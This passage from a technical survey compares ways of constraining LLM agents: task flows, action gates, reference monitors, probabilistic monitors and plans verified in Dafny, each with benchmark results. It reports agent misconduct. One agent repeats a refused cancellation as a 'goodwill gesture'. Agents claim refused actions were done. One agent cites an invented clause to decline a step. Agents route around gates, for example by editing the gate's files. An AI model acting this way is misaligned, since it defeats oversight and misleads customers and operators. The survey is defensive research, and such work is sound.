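The word "flow" meant different things in the two experiments. In JourneyBench, code chose each branch by evaluating a tool's result, whereas in the LangGraph version a model chose and could err each time. Based on the paper's counts of turns and calls, an insurance conversation needed roughly four routing calls. If, hypothetically, the router chose correctly 95% of the time, about 19% of these conversations would take a wrong branch at least once, which is close to the failure rate in the table.

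LangGraph did not force this choice, since developers can write its branch conditions as code, as *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) points out. The paper's router uses a graph algorithm to get around broken tools and calls a model only when no path is left. It handled all 19 test scenarios with nine model calls, compared with 123 for an agent that made every decision itself. A fixed workflow made even fewer decisions but failed silently in three scenarios where several things broke at once, because code routes reliably only among situations its developer has provided for.

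Some branches in Dennis and colleagues' flowcharts would be easy to code. The travel agent has to know the destination, dates, number of travellers and budget before it presents any options. In Rasa, the model would fill four slots and the code would prompt for any that were empty. The model could still misread the budget, but it would not have to judge on every pass whether the information was complete. Other branches depend on whether the customer is having second thoughts, which no tool result can establish. Code can choose the path at such a branch only after a model has turned the customer's words into a value.

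*LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that branching, looping and sequencing belong in code however capable the model is, because sampling from a model cannot guarantee that it will follow the steps exactly. This doesn't contradict the results of Dennis and colleagues, who measured how often conversations went well, because a better model can raise that rate without guaranteeing that it will follow the steps.

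### Whether newer models still benefit

Model strength could also explain the disagreement. The JourneyBench models date from 2024, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 dates from September 2025. Dennis and colleagues expect that weaker models might benefit from orchestration.

*Adding Determinism to a Dialogue Agent for a Robotic Environment* (Garcia, Cocola and Aceta, 2026) gives this some support. It compares a single prompt with a coded state machine for an agent that guides a worker through demonstrating a task to a factory robot. In the state machine, one model call identifies the action the worker wants, code checks whether the current state permits it, and a second call writes the reply. Garcia and colleagues tested six small models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, two of them both with and without reasoning before answering.

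The state machine raised the average share of correct actions for every model, by 1 to 30 percentage points. The two models with a reasoning mode each gained 12 points with reasoning off, but only 5 and 1 points with it on. The state machine lowered accuracy in some situations. For example, when the worker was unsure what to do, it reduced the larger of these two models' share of correct actions from 94% to 81% with reasoning on. It also added 2 to 45 seconds to each turn on the hardware used in the tests.

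A third experiment suggests that model strength is not the whole story. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuide*, tested GPT-5.4, which is newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, on tasks from τ²-bench. They turned each policy into a flow and tried it in the agent's prompt. They also tried an outside checker, a second copy of the model that reads the conversation before each of the agent's replies and tells the agent what to do next. With the flow, the checker judges which steps the agent has completed, and code stores the position. The figures are pass^4, which requires success in all four attempts:

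| Domain | Policy text only | Flow in the prompt | Checker without the flow | Checker with the flow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline | 46% | 48% | 52% | 62% |
| Retail | 57.5% | 35% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Telecom | 25% | 32.5% | 35% | 67.5% |

Putting the flow in the prompt raised scores slightly in two domains and lowered them sharply in retail. On the 19 telecom tasks that required a change to the customer's account or device, the first three designs each scored 5%, and the checker with the flow scored 68%. The task sets are small (50 for the airline and 40 for each of the others), and the airline scores have the problems described earlier, but the telecom gap of 12 tasks out of 19 is hard to dismiss.

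This result also complicates the case against using a model for routing, because the checker that determines which steps are complete is itself a model. It differs from the LangGraph router in two ways. The agent keeps its full instructions and receives the checker's advice in addition, instead of working from one step's template. The checker is also given the whole policy and flow, and it accepts a fact only if a tool result confirms it. Dennis and colleagues attribute some of their failures to an agent that was given one step at a time, which fits both results.

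A developer could avoid the problem by showing the model the whole procedure while letting code control which tools it can use at each step. None of these experiments tested exactly that. Kang and colleagues come closest, but their system blocks only the first unauthorised change after each customer message, so an agent that immediately tries again will get through. Designers of action gates have to decide how strictly the task state should limit the agent.

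### What the scores reveal about safety

The agents in Dennis and colleagues' experiment had no tools, so they could not issue a forbidden refund or open an account without a check. The judge recorded a failure when it thought the conversation had not properly reached the end of the procedure, so the experiment measured something closer to a liveness property than a safety property. In the published insurance example, the agent with the full prompt told a customer that it had confirmed their information and that they had premium cover. It had no database to confirm this with, yet the judge gave the conversation 5 out of 5 for completing the procedure. The LangGraph agent also only appeared to verify the customer, so the example doesn't favour either design, but it does show that the score doesn't distinguish real checks from pretend ones.

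The prompt's single failure in 200 Zoom conversations is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.4%.

JourneyBench comes much closer to measuring conformance, because an agent that skips a required call scores zero. But an agent that stops too early and harms nobody also scores zero. Some zeros were not the agent's fault, since the simulated customer sometimes invented a missing detail or left before the end. GPT-4o's score of 0.857 therefore doesn't mean it broke a rule in 14% of conversations. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) instead grades agents on τ-bench with separate audits of what they did and what they said about the policy.

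The strongest safety claim for the state machine comes from its design. If the credit tool is available only at the credit step, and the only way into that step is a successful identity check, then no run can check an applicant's credit before their identity. The proof has the same form as the one for cancellations and doesn't depend on the model, so it holds for Llama 3.3, which scored 0.330, as well as for GPT-4o. It covers only the order of steps, so it doesn't rule out errors such as the credit score of 700 that an agent took from the tool's description. If one step contains several tools, their order needs a separate argument.

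Reaching a step in the right order also doesn't prove that the agent did the work. *StateGate* (Huang, Fu et al., 2026) reports a test in which agents searched a piece of software for a hidden security flaw. An agent in a LangGraph workflow with gates between the stages extracted 25,232 source files, examined 19 of them and missed the flaw. In the paper's own system, a program checked the files on disk before letting the agent move on. That agent extracted 178 files, examined all of them and found the flaw. This was a single task, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. An airline can avoid the problem for the flown check, because the check is a function call with a recorded result. It is harder to avoid for a step such as explaining a cancellation fee, where the only record is the agent's own words.

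## Gates that refuse forbidden actions

An airline can make the flown check compulsory without writing a task flow. It can let the agent choose its own steps and put an action gate between the agent and its tools. Each time the model proposes a tool call, the gate does four things:

1. It intercepts the call before the function runs.
2. It adds the call to the record of the run, which lists every completed call with its arguments and result.
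3. It evaluates each specification on the extended record.
4. If every specification holds, it runs the function and stores the result. If one fails, it removes the call from the record and returns an error that names the broken rule.

The agent's loop carries on after a refusal, so the model can try something else, explain the rule to the customer or transfer them.

He and colleagues' formula for the airline's rule covers every cancellation in a run. A gate only has to test the newest call, because the earlier ones have already passed and nothing later can remove a check from the record. If h is the record and b is a booking number, the rule becomes:

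allow Cancel(b) ⇔ h contains NoFlown(b) with the result "true"

Suppose a customer has two bookings, A17 and B42:

| Run | Proposed call | Record before the call | Gate's decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal | NoFlown(A17) | Empty | Allow (the result is "true") |
| Legal | Cancel(A17) | NoFlown(A17) = true | Allow |
| Illegal | NoFlown(A17) | Empty | Allow (the result is "true") |
| Illegal | Cancel(B42) | NoFlown(A17) = true | Refuse |

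In the illegal run, the agent tries to cancel booking B42 after checking a different booking. The gate refuses, and the agent can then run the check on B42. If the customer has already flown part of that trip, the check will return "false", and the gate will refuse the cancellation however often the agent tries.

This fixes the proof that failed for the open-ended agent. The agent can still propose a cancellation at any point, but the function runs only if the record contains a clear check on the same booking. This holds for any model and customer, as long as the gate works and the agent has no other way to cancel.

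### Three requirements from 1972

In 1972, a panel on computer security for the US Air Force faced a similar problem. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Operating systems had over 100,000 instructions, and so much of that code had unrestricted access to memory that a mistake almost anywhere could let a malicious user read secret files. The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every access a program attempts against what its user is allowed to do. It set three requirements:

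- Nobody can tamper with the monitor.
- The monitor checks every access.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test thoroughly.

An action gate can fail any of these requirements. An agent with a shell that can edit the gate's files can change the rules or add a false entry to the record. An agent with a browser logged in to the staff website can bypass the gate, just as it can bypass a restricted tool list. If the gate uses a language model to decide whether each call is acceptable, nobody can check its decisions in every case.

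Checking every access also depends on knowing every way to perform an action. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, gives the example of a rule against sending messages after reading a file. There may be many ways to send a message, some deep in the system, and the rule works only if whoever writes it has found them all. An airline would have to check whether any other tool, such as one that edits a booking's status, can also cancel the booking.

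The Air Force panel saw little value in testing alone. It noted that failing to break into a large system was no reason to certify it, because there might still be another way in.

### Why a gate cannot make good things happen

Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if all it can do is watch a run and stop it before a forbidden step. The monitor has the steps so far, but no information about what the program will do next or would have done in other circumstances. The argument has three steps:

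1. The monitor judges each run by itself, so the rule must say of any single run whether it is acceptable.
2. The monitor can't let a bad run continue in the hope that a later step will put it right, because the run might end first. If a beginning τ is unacceptable, every continuation τσ must therefore be unacceptable too: ¬P(τ) ⇒ ¬P(τσ) for all σ.
3. The monitor must reject a bad run after finitely many steps. So every unacceptable run σ has some point i at which its first i steps are already unacceptable: ¬P(σ) ⇒ ∃i ¬P(σ[..i]).

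Any run that breaks the rule has a finite beginning that already breaks it (by the third step), and nothing that follows can repair the violation (by the second). This is what makes a rule a safety property, so a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties.

A monitor therefore cannot enforce a liveness property, such as an eventual refund. The monitor should never stop the run, because stopping it would ensure that the agent never issued the refund. In Schneider's example, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except providing the service, but the seller can still fail to act.

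A gate can't enforce some safety properties either. For example, it can't enforce the seven-day deadline for refunds, because it can't stop time from passing. Schneider shows that a gate can enforce a deadline measured in program steps, because it can halt the program before the deadline passes. Halting the program would satisfy the rule but leave the customer without a refund.

Rules about what an outsider can infer fail at the first step of the argument, because a single run can't show whether they were broken. For example, whether an agent's reply reveals something about a customer's card number depends on what the agent would have said if the number had been different. According to Schneider, monitors that are said to enforce such rules actually enforce something stricter. CaMeL's tags fit this description, since a policy that blocks every address from an untrusted channel also blocks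 Bob's real address.

Making a gate's rules stricter never violates a safety property, because it only forbids more runs. Gates are therefore easy to combine, because two gates in a row enforce both sets of rules. For the same reason, the safety guarantee doesn't limit how many harmless actions a gate blocks.

### Gates that hold back or add actions

Schneider's monitor ends the whole run, which would be a drastic response to one bad tool call. *Edit automata* (Ligatti and colleagues, 2005) analyses monitors that can also suppress an action and let the program continue, or insert new actions. These monitors can enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

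Suppose the airline wants every run to contain both the cancellation and the refund, or neither. This is not a safety property, because a run that has cancelled but not yet refunded breaks the rule, but the next step can fix it. A monitor that can only stop runs would have to stop this one at the cancellation. An editing monitor can hold the cancellation back until the agent issues the refund, then let both through. If the agent never issues the refund, the booking stays unchanged.

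If the agent doesn't issue a refund, the monitor still can't make it do so. The monitor can only insert the refund itself, and it then has to work out the right amount and when to act. A monitor that does this part of the agent's job is harder to keep small enough to check. Holding calls back is also a problem if the agent needs the result of the cancellation to decide what to do next.

Most gates for agents only refuse calls and let the agent continue. They can prevent a wrong action, but the agent still has to find the right one.

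### Hard rules and predicted risk

AgentSpec, a well-known gate for LLM agents, checks each action against developer-written rules as the agent runs. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) point out in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* that such gates typically list what is forbidden but don't model what the agent has already done for the user. They mention a newer system, AgentLTL, that checks rules against the whole record and blocks any call that would break one. The airline's rule needs either a gate like AgentLTL or one that looks up the flown flights itself.

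Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, object that hard rules can act too late. A rule that a car must not hit another vehicle is useless once the crash is unavoidable. Schneider's theory has the same limit, since it assumes that the monitor can always stop the next step. ProbGuard instead predicts trouble:

1. Experts choose true-or-false conditions that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen.
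2. A program counts how often each combination of conditions led to each other combination in past runs. In one example, the stove was off and the robot was in the kitchen 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step in 31 of these. The estimated probability is about 17%.
3. During a new run, the monitor uses these probabilities to calculate the chance that the robot will stay safe from now on.
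4. If that chance falls below a threshold, the monitor prompts the agent to reconsider, or halts it.

A step that never occurred in the logs could still occur later, so ProbGuard doesn't give it a probability of zero. It adds a small constant α to the count for every step that is physically possible. If n_ij is the number of times state i led to state j, n_i is the total number of steps out of i, and k_i is the number of possible next states, the estimate is:

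(n_ij + α) / (n_i + αk_i)

This is the opposite of how Cho and colleagues treated rare steps when they inferred state machines from logs, and it is safer.

In household tasks, ProbGuard reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% when it prompted the agent to reconsider, and task completion stayed at 80% of its original level. Halting the agent under the strictest setting reduced unsafe behaviour by 94% but left more tasks unfinished. In simulated driving, ProbGuard warned of violations up to 15.8 seconds ahead at a threshold that caused no false alarms, and up to 38.7 seconds ahead at stricter thresholds. It added less than 50 milliseconds of delay in the household tasks and about 100 milliseconds in driving.

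These reductions are useful, but they don't guarantee safety. A run can go wrong while its estimated risk is low, and the monitor will sometimes interrupt a run that would have been fine. The estimates also come from past behaviour, so an update to the model can make them wrong. Prediction is worth these drawbacks when refusing any single step would come too late, as with a car already moving too fast. But a cancellation takes effect only when the function runs, so a hard rule can stop it at the last moment.

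### Showing, telling and refusing

A gate needs an accurate task state, and a developer who has one could show it to the agent instead of building a gate. Zhang and colleagues measured how much difference enforcing the state makes compared with showing it. They simulated 44-turn purchasing projects in which a user asks an agent to carry out steps such as selecting a vendor and placing an order. The user asks for steps out of order and changes the plan halfway through, cancelling one step.

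The projects also contain traps. The user asks for two steps too early, mentions two finished steps again without asking for a redo, and asks about the cancelled step. The user also makes one genuine request to redo a step. To carry out a step, the agent writes a line with that step's code and the number of the current request, so a program can score the result exactly. A project counts as a success only if the agent carries out every step it should and none it shouldn't.

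The agent worked in one of four conditions:

- It had only the instructions and the conversation so far.
- It also saw an accurate checklist of every step's status.
- It got a directive about each request, such as to carry out the step now or to leave a finished step alone.
- It got the same directives, and a gate refused to record any step that was blocked, cancelled or already done.

In the last two conditions, the agent's own model read the instructions and listed the steps and their prerequisites. Ordinary code marked a step as done only when the agent produced a valid line for it. A separate call to the model, the matcher, identified which step each message referred to.

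The results for projects with ten steps were as follows, with 128 projects in each cell:

| Condition | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation only | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| Accurate checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| Directives | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| Directives and gate | 98% | 95% | 98% |

An accurate checklist helped surprisingly little. In one project, the agent obtained an insurance certificate. When the user mentioned the certificate again five turns later, the agent noted that the checklist marked the step as done, but repeated the step.

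Zhang and colleagues replayed 248 of these moments with Qwen3-235B, changing one thing at a time. With only the conversation, the agent repeated the finished step 21% of the time. The checklist reduced this to 10%, and a directive not to redo the step reduced it to 1%. When they erased the agent's own earlier line for the step, the rate rose to 79%. In most of the repeats, the agent checked the prerequisites, found that they were met, and went ahead without mentioning that the step was finished.

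The 98% in the bottom row mostly measures whether the gate's task state is right and reveals little about the agent, since a trivial program that carries out every request, without any memory, scores 99% behind the same gate. Part of the gap between the last two rows comes from the scoring, which penalises an agent for quoting a step's code while declining to do it. When Zhang and colleagues removed this penalty, directives scored 90% on the ten-step projects, and the gate's lead was no longer statistically significant.

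Qwen3-235B made far fewer mistakes with reasoning, so the gate refused only four lines across 128 projects, compared with 23 without reasoning. The difference between directives and the gate was not significant at any project size.

A stronger model may not need either. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning enabled and only the conversation to work from, completed 16 of 32 projects when the instructions didn't say that each step should happen once. It completed all 32 when one sentence saying so was added, although 32 successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 9%.

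The gate was not expensive to run. Agents wrote shorter replies when they had directives, which saved enough tokens to offset the matcher's calls.

### How a gate goes wrong

The gate prevented nearly every forbidden step, so most of its failures were omissions. Zhang and colleagues traced 68 of these across 1,280 projects with Qwen3-235B:

| Cause | Omissions |
| --- | --- |
| The task state wrongly marked the step as blocked | 35 |
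| The agent declined a step it had been told to do | 17 |
| The agent wrote the wrong code or request number | 16 |

The 35 in the top row were over-blocked. In 21 of them, the agent wrote the right line and the gate refused it. In the other 14, the agent never got as far as writing that line. All 35 came from mistakes the model made when it turned the instructions into a task state. It left out a step's code, kept a cancelled step as a prerequisite, or invented a prerequisite that made the order circular. Leaving out a code is especially damaging because nobody can then complete that step or anything that depends on it.

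These mistakes are easy to find without an answer key. A simple program that checked for missing codes, leftover cancelled steps and circular prerequisites flagged 56 projects, including every one with an over-blocked step. Zhang and colleagues calculated that using only directives in the flagged projects would have avoided every refusal of a correct line.

In nine of the agent's own omissions, all with reasoning on, it declined a step by citing a nonexistent clause about the project being terminated.

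To see how much the gate depends on its task state, Zhang and colleagues corrupted it at random. They used the larger projects, with 15 steps:

| Average errors added per project | Projects completed |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 98% |
| 0.8 | 72% |
| 1.9 | 41% |
| 6.5 | 6% |

Marking an unfinished step as done was the worst error. All 12 projects with only this corruption failed, while none of the 16 with only a removed prerequisite failed because of it. Most of the damage came from the directives. The agent was told that a step was finished, so it never attempted the step and the gate had nothing to refuse. Rebuilding the list of finished steps from the agent's accepted lines would have corrected nearly all of these decisions, so a developer should keep a log of those lines separate from the gate's working state.

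Ordinary changes in wording caused trouble too. In the main experiment, the user's requests closely followed the names of the steps, and the matcher was almost always right. Zhang and colleagues then had another model rephrase the requests in 64 projects:

| Condition | Original wording | New wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation only | 41% | 50% |
| Accurate checklist | 62% | 61% |
| Directives | 92% | 58% |
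| Directives and gate | 100% | 78% |

The matcher still identified about 98% of requests correctly, but each project had 19 requests, and a single mistake failed the project. Nearly all the mistakes came from one phrase, "the major equipment acquisition", which the matcher took for a different equipment step. If that step was already done, the agent received an unqualified instruction to do nothing, and followed it. The same agent understood the phrase correctly from the conversation alone. This is the familiar problem of a correct step from a wrong state, but here the added machinery introduced the misunderstanding.

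When a request could refer to either of two available steps, the agent should have asked which one the user meant. With the gate in place, it picked one without asking 32 times out of 111, about as often as with no help. The gate could confirm that both steps were allowed, but it couldn't determine which one the user wanted.

When a gate refuses an action, the agent may also tell the user that the action was done. The agent normally learned about a refusal only on the next turn, after it had already replied. With Qwen3.6-35B, 70 of 86 refused lines appeared in replies that read as if the agent had done the work. When the gate reported the refusal immediately and let the agent rewrite its reply, this happened in none of 89 cases, and the success rate stayed the same. An airline would want immediate reporting, since a customer who wrongly thinks their flight is cancelled won't call back.

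### Legal steps that add up to the wrong thing

Zhang and colleagues also tested a version in which the agent used real software tools, and there the gate did no better than directives for Qwen3.6-35B, at 88% for both. When the user asked for a blocked step, the agent sometimes completed the missing prerequisites itself and then did the step. The gate allowed these calls because each was legal when the agent made it, but the user had not asked for the extra work.

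A stricter gate that refused every step except the one requested raised success to 96%. It eliminated both kinds of error, but with only 50 projects per condition, the gain in success could be due to chance. This gate would also depend more on the matcher, because it would refuse the right step if the matcher misidentified the request.

The airline's policy has a similar loophole. A customer whose booking doesn't qualify for cancellation can upgrade it to business class, which does qualify, and then cancel. A gate that checks each call against the current booking will allow both calls. In one of the benchmark's tasks, this is the official solution. An airline that objects to it needs a rule about the sequence of calls.

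### The gate on the airline tasks

The airline tasks in τ²-bench were a fairer test, because Zhang and colleagues had not designed them. They had Qwen3-235B turn the policy into 16 rules, and ordinary code checked every proposed change against these rules and the current database. They compared this gate with two softer designs. One showed the agent which rules applied to a booking but blocked nothing. The other refused a forbidden call once, explained why, and let it through if the agent repeated it. Each design ran all 50 tasks twice:

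| Design | Tasks completed | Conversations with a wrong change | Changes that broke a rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No gate | 39% | 54% | 26 |
| Rules shown | 52% | 38% | 4 |
| Refused once, then allowed | 49% | 44% | 8 |
| Gate | 54% | 35% | 0 |

The gate raised task completion by 15 percentage points (95% interval 4 to 26). Showing the agent the rules raised it almost as much, and the differences among the three designs could be due to chance. The gate's clear advantage is in the last column. When the agent could override a refusal, it sometimes did so under pressure from the customer. In one conversation, the customer said that a colleague had already approved the cancellation, and the agent repeated the refused call as a "goodwill gesture".

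Even with the gate in place, more than a third of conversations contained a wrong change. The agent might pick the wrong flight or charge the wrong card while making a change that the policy allows, and eligibility rules can't detect these errors.

The gate also had no working rule against cancelling a partly flown trip. Zhang and colleagues removed the rule after finding that some of the benchmark's reference solutions cancel such bookings. An airline that meant its policy literally would consider those cancellations breaches, but refusing them would count as over-blocking on the benchmark. A measured over-blocking rate can therefore be wrong if the reference solutions are wrong, even when the rules contain no errors.

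With the final rules, the gate would have allowed all 49 changes in the reference solutions, but this was partly luck. When Zhang and colleagues had a model write the rules again from the same policy, the new set would have refused 10 of the 49, mostly because it was stricter about basic economy tickets. They found this using the benchmark's answers. A real airline would need its own set of known good changes to test the rules before enforcing them.

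A gate's success also depends on the agent responding sensibly to refusals. In one task, the gate refused to let the agent cancel a booking that didn't qualify, and the agent correctly responded by explaining the four grounds for cancellation to the customer. Dantas and colleagues describe a much worse result from another study of customer-service tasks. A gate blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The finding comes from a single study, and Dantas and colleagues give it their lowest certainty rating, but it is still a good reason to consider giving the agent a verified plan to follow after a refusal.

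### When the gate has to judge free text

The gate did worst on PM-Bench, a test of whether an agent remembers to act at the right time. The test simulates a week in 80 steps and gives the agent 81 tasks, each due when a certain event occurs, at a certain hour, or when a hidden condition changes. Missed and wrong actions both lower the score, and a perfect agent would get 1.

No database records whether "when the delivery arrives" has come true in a paragraph of text. A language model has to judge it. Zhang and colleagues tried one gate that refused any action the matcher had not judged to be due, and another that refused only actions already finished or cancelled:

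| Condition | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation only | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Record of tasks shown | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Directives | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Gate that judges what is due | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Gate that checks only finished or cancelled | 0.72 | 0.66 |

The smaller model's matcher recognised only 37% of the actions that were due. The gate that relied on it refused about 22 actions per run, including about 17 correct ones, and the agent would have done better with no help. Showing the agent the record worked best for the larger model and as well as anything else for the smaller one. All the runs used the same simulated week, so the exact scores may not carry over to other schedules, but the drop clearly came from the gate refusing correct actions.

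### When enforcement pays

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a gate helps when an agent often makes mistakes that are detectable from the recorded state. It changes nothing when such mistakes are rare, and it can do harm when its decisions are wrong.

A developer can estimate how common these mistakes are before installing a gate, by running the rules over logs of past conversations. On the airline tasks, the rules found a forbidden change in this share of conversations:

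| Model | Conversations with a forbidden change |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3-235B | 24% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 24% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 3.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3% |

Model size is a poor guide to how often a model breaks the rules, since the smallest Qwen model broke them least. That rate also limits how much refusals can improve task completion. For Qwen3.6-35B, refusals could fix at most 7 of 200 conversations, and completion rose from 73% to 75.5%, a difference well within the noise. Most of the model's wrong changes were permitted calls with the wrong details.

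The same applies to the benchmark's other domains. The retail tools already refuse most forbidden changes. In telecom, Qwen3-235B made a change outside the reference solution in 54% of conversations, often turning on roaming that nobody had asked for, but the policy allowed all of these changes.

The claim that the gate "changes nothing" applies only to task scores. Qwen3.6-35B made seven forbidden changes in 200 conversations without the gate and none with it. At that rate, the gate would stop about 35,000 forbidden changes a year at an airline with a million conversations annually, even if the completion rate stayed the same.

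## Plans and programs checked before the agent acts

When a gate refuses a call, the agent has to find another way forward, and it may already have taken steps it can't undo. Soteria, the framework in which He and colleagues wrote the airline's rule as a formula, checks the whole plan before the agent makes any tool calls. It also has a gate in case the agent doesn't follow the plan.

Soteria works in four stages:

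1. For each domain, a language model and a person turn the written policy into formulas and give every tool a contract.
2. For each request, the model writes a plan as a graph of steps and conditions.
3. A verifier checks every path through the plan. If a check fails, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to eight times.
4. The agent works through the plan while a gate checks each tool call.

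A contract consists of a precondition on a tool's input and a postcondition on its output. A payment tool's contract might require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee that the tool returns a confirmation number.

The formulas cover the order of calls and where their values come from. One example requires the amount of a refund to come from a lookup of the same booking, so that the agent can't make it up:

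∀c : Refund. ∃c′ : GetBooking. c′.result ⇝ c.amount ∧ c′.booking = c.booking

The wavy arrow means the amount depends on the result of the lookup. This is weaker than requiring the right amount, since an amount equal to twice the fare would also depend on the lookup.

A language model drafted the formulas, and He and colleagues compared them with the policy clause by clause and added what was missing. This took a few hours per domain and produced 24 formulas for the airline, 33 for retail and 41 for a third set of tasks.

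### How the verifier rejects the cancellation plan

He and colleagues call their plans guarded transition systems. Each state in the graph is a stage of the procedure, each transition performs at most one action, and a guard is a condition that must be true before the plan can take a transition. The faulty cancellation plan looks roughly like this:

```
LOOKUP:       booking = get_booking(id)         then CHECK_AGE
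CHECK_AGE:    hours = hours_since(booking)      then CHECK_RULES
CHECK_RULES:  if hours <= 24                    then DO_CANCEL
              otherwise                         then NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL:    cancel(id)                        then DONE
```

Soteria translates the plan into Dafny, an established program verifier, which treats the booking's age and the tools' outputs as unknowns, so one proof covers every possible booking. For each state s, a formula Σ(s) describes everything that could be true when the plan gets there. Dafny uses this formula for three checks.

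**Contracts.** Every tool call must satisfy the tool's precondition. If g is the guard on the transition and P is the precondition, Dafny has to prove Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P.

**Progress.** The plan must not get stuck. Each state must be reachable in some run, and at least one of its guards must always be true there: Σ(s) ⇒ (g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ). The faulty plan passes this check because every booking is either at most 24 hours old or more than 24 hours old.

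**Policy.** Every path must satisfy every formula. Dafny keeps a log of each kind of call that the formulas mention, which exists only inside the proof. If C is the log of cancellations and F is the log of flown checks, the airline's rule becomes:

∀i < |C|. ∃j < |F|. F[j].step < C[i].step ∧ F[j].booking = C[i].booking ∧ F[j].result = true

On the path to DONE, C has one entry and F is empty, so no j can satisfy the formula for that cancellation. The path to NOT_PERMITTED passes because it contains no cancellations, but Dafny rejects the plan if any path fails. The error message identifies the broken rule, and the model can then add the missing check.

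The model's new plan must also use the result of the flown check. If the plan runs the check but cancels regardless of the result, Dafny will reject it again, because the result could be false.

These checks can't show whether the plan is helpful. A plan that looked up the booking and then stopped would pass all three, even if the customer was entitled to cancel.

The proof assumes that the tools behave as their contracts describe. Plans also can't contain loops, so that Dafny has a finite number of paths to check. A plan may include a step that needs the model's judgement, such as choosing suitable flights, but only if the plan also gives a condition on the output that a program can test during the run.

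Long plans give the model more chances to make mistakes, so Soteria has a library of sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds. Dafny verifies each sub-plan once, and a larger plan can then call it like a tool with its own contract. With the sub-plans, GPT-5.4-mini produced a verified plan in 65 of 68 planning attempts, each with up to eight retries. Without them, it succeeded in 38 of 60.

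### When the agent leaves the plan

A verified plan guarantees the agent's behavior only if something makes the agent follow it. Soteria's strict mode does this by permitting only the calls the plan allows next. If a customer asks to cancel one booking and look up another, but the plan covers only the cancellation, strict mode blocks the harmless lookup.

The experiments used a looser mode. The agent sees the plan as a flowchart that shrinks as results arrive, but it can call any tool. The gate checks each call against the contracts and formulas. It blocks a cancellation if the agent hasn't checked whether the flight has already been flown, even if the model failed to produce a fully verified plan. When the gate blocks a call, the agent can consult the flowchart for another route. If a tool returns something that breaks its own contract, Soteria stops the run, because the proof relied on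 that contract.

Plan checks can also cover liveness requirements, which a gate can't enforce. For example, one rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, and Dafny can reject any plan that omits this step. Only two of the 98 published formulas require a later action, and both concern reading back files. All the airline and retail formulas are safety properties.

### Results on 207 tasks

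He and colleagues tested Soteria on the 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, and on 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a set of long jobs involving files, documents and command lines. They compared it with an unguarded agent and three guardrails. NeMo Guardrails uses a language model to judge each call, while AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts check calls against written rules.

Soteria had no violations in any of the three sets with any of the four models. The best conformance for any alternative was 93%. The table shows the share of tasks completed without breaking a rule, first for the best alternative (including the unguarded agent), then for Soteria:

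| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

The gains for Opus on airline and retail tasks are very large, and they include tasks it would otherwise have failed. Unguarded, Opus completed 64% of the airline tasks, including those where it broke a rule, so removing every violation would still have left it well short of the 88% it reached with the guard.

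Each result in the table comes from a single run, and a repeat with GPT-5.4-mini was less impressive. Over five runs of the airline tasks, with three planning retries instead of eight, Soteria averaged 50.8% task success (95% interval 46.3 to 55.3) and AgentSpec 48.0% (45.5 to 50.5). That difference could easily be noise, but the difference in conformance remained, at 100% against 91.2%.

### Whether safety costs anything

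He and colleagues conclude that safety and utility "need not be traded off". This holds if a task completed with a violation counts as a failure, as it does in the table above, but not if every completed task counts as a success. On Toolathlon, unguarded Opus completed 30.2% of the tasks (13), but only 11.6% (five) without a violation. With Soteria, it completed 18.6% (eight), all without a violation. Haiku's completions fell from seven to four.

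Whether those lost completions matter depends on what the violations were. On Toolathlon, most came from writing a file without first looking at what was there, or without reading it back. The user would see Soteria's result as a loss if the file was correct anyway, but would probably prefer an unfinished task to having the agent overwrite somebody's work.

The baseline for Opus on retail also looks weak. He and colleagues measured 53.5%, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the unguarded model completed 91.9% of the retail tasks, averaged over five trials. He and colleagues ran the model at low reasoning effort, whereas Anthropic used the maximum. Other differences in the set-up may have contributed to the gap, and Anthropic's figure includes any tasks completed with a violation.

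Soteria's plan seems to have helped so much in the low-effort runs because it specified which change to make and when. Without the plan, Opus called the expected function only 57% of the time across the retail tasks that required a change. In one failure, it made 11 calls to identify a customer, an order and the products for an exchange, then transferred the customer to a human. More reasoning may prevent many of these failures without a plan, so the gain of 44 percentage points probably overstates what Soteria would add to a model at full effort. Soteria would still add the guarantee, and a success rate of 90.4% suggests that the guarantee need not reduce capability much on retail tasks.

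Soteria's effect on cost depended on the type of task. These are the figures for Opus:

| Tasks | Cost per task, unguarded | Cost per task, Soteria | Cost per clean success, unguarded | Cost per clean success, Soteria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline | $0.318 | $0.796 | $0.61 | $0.90 |
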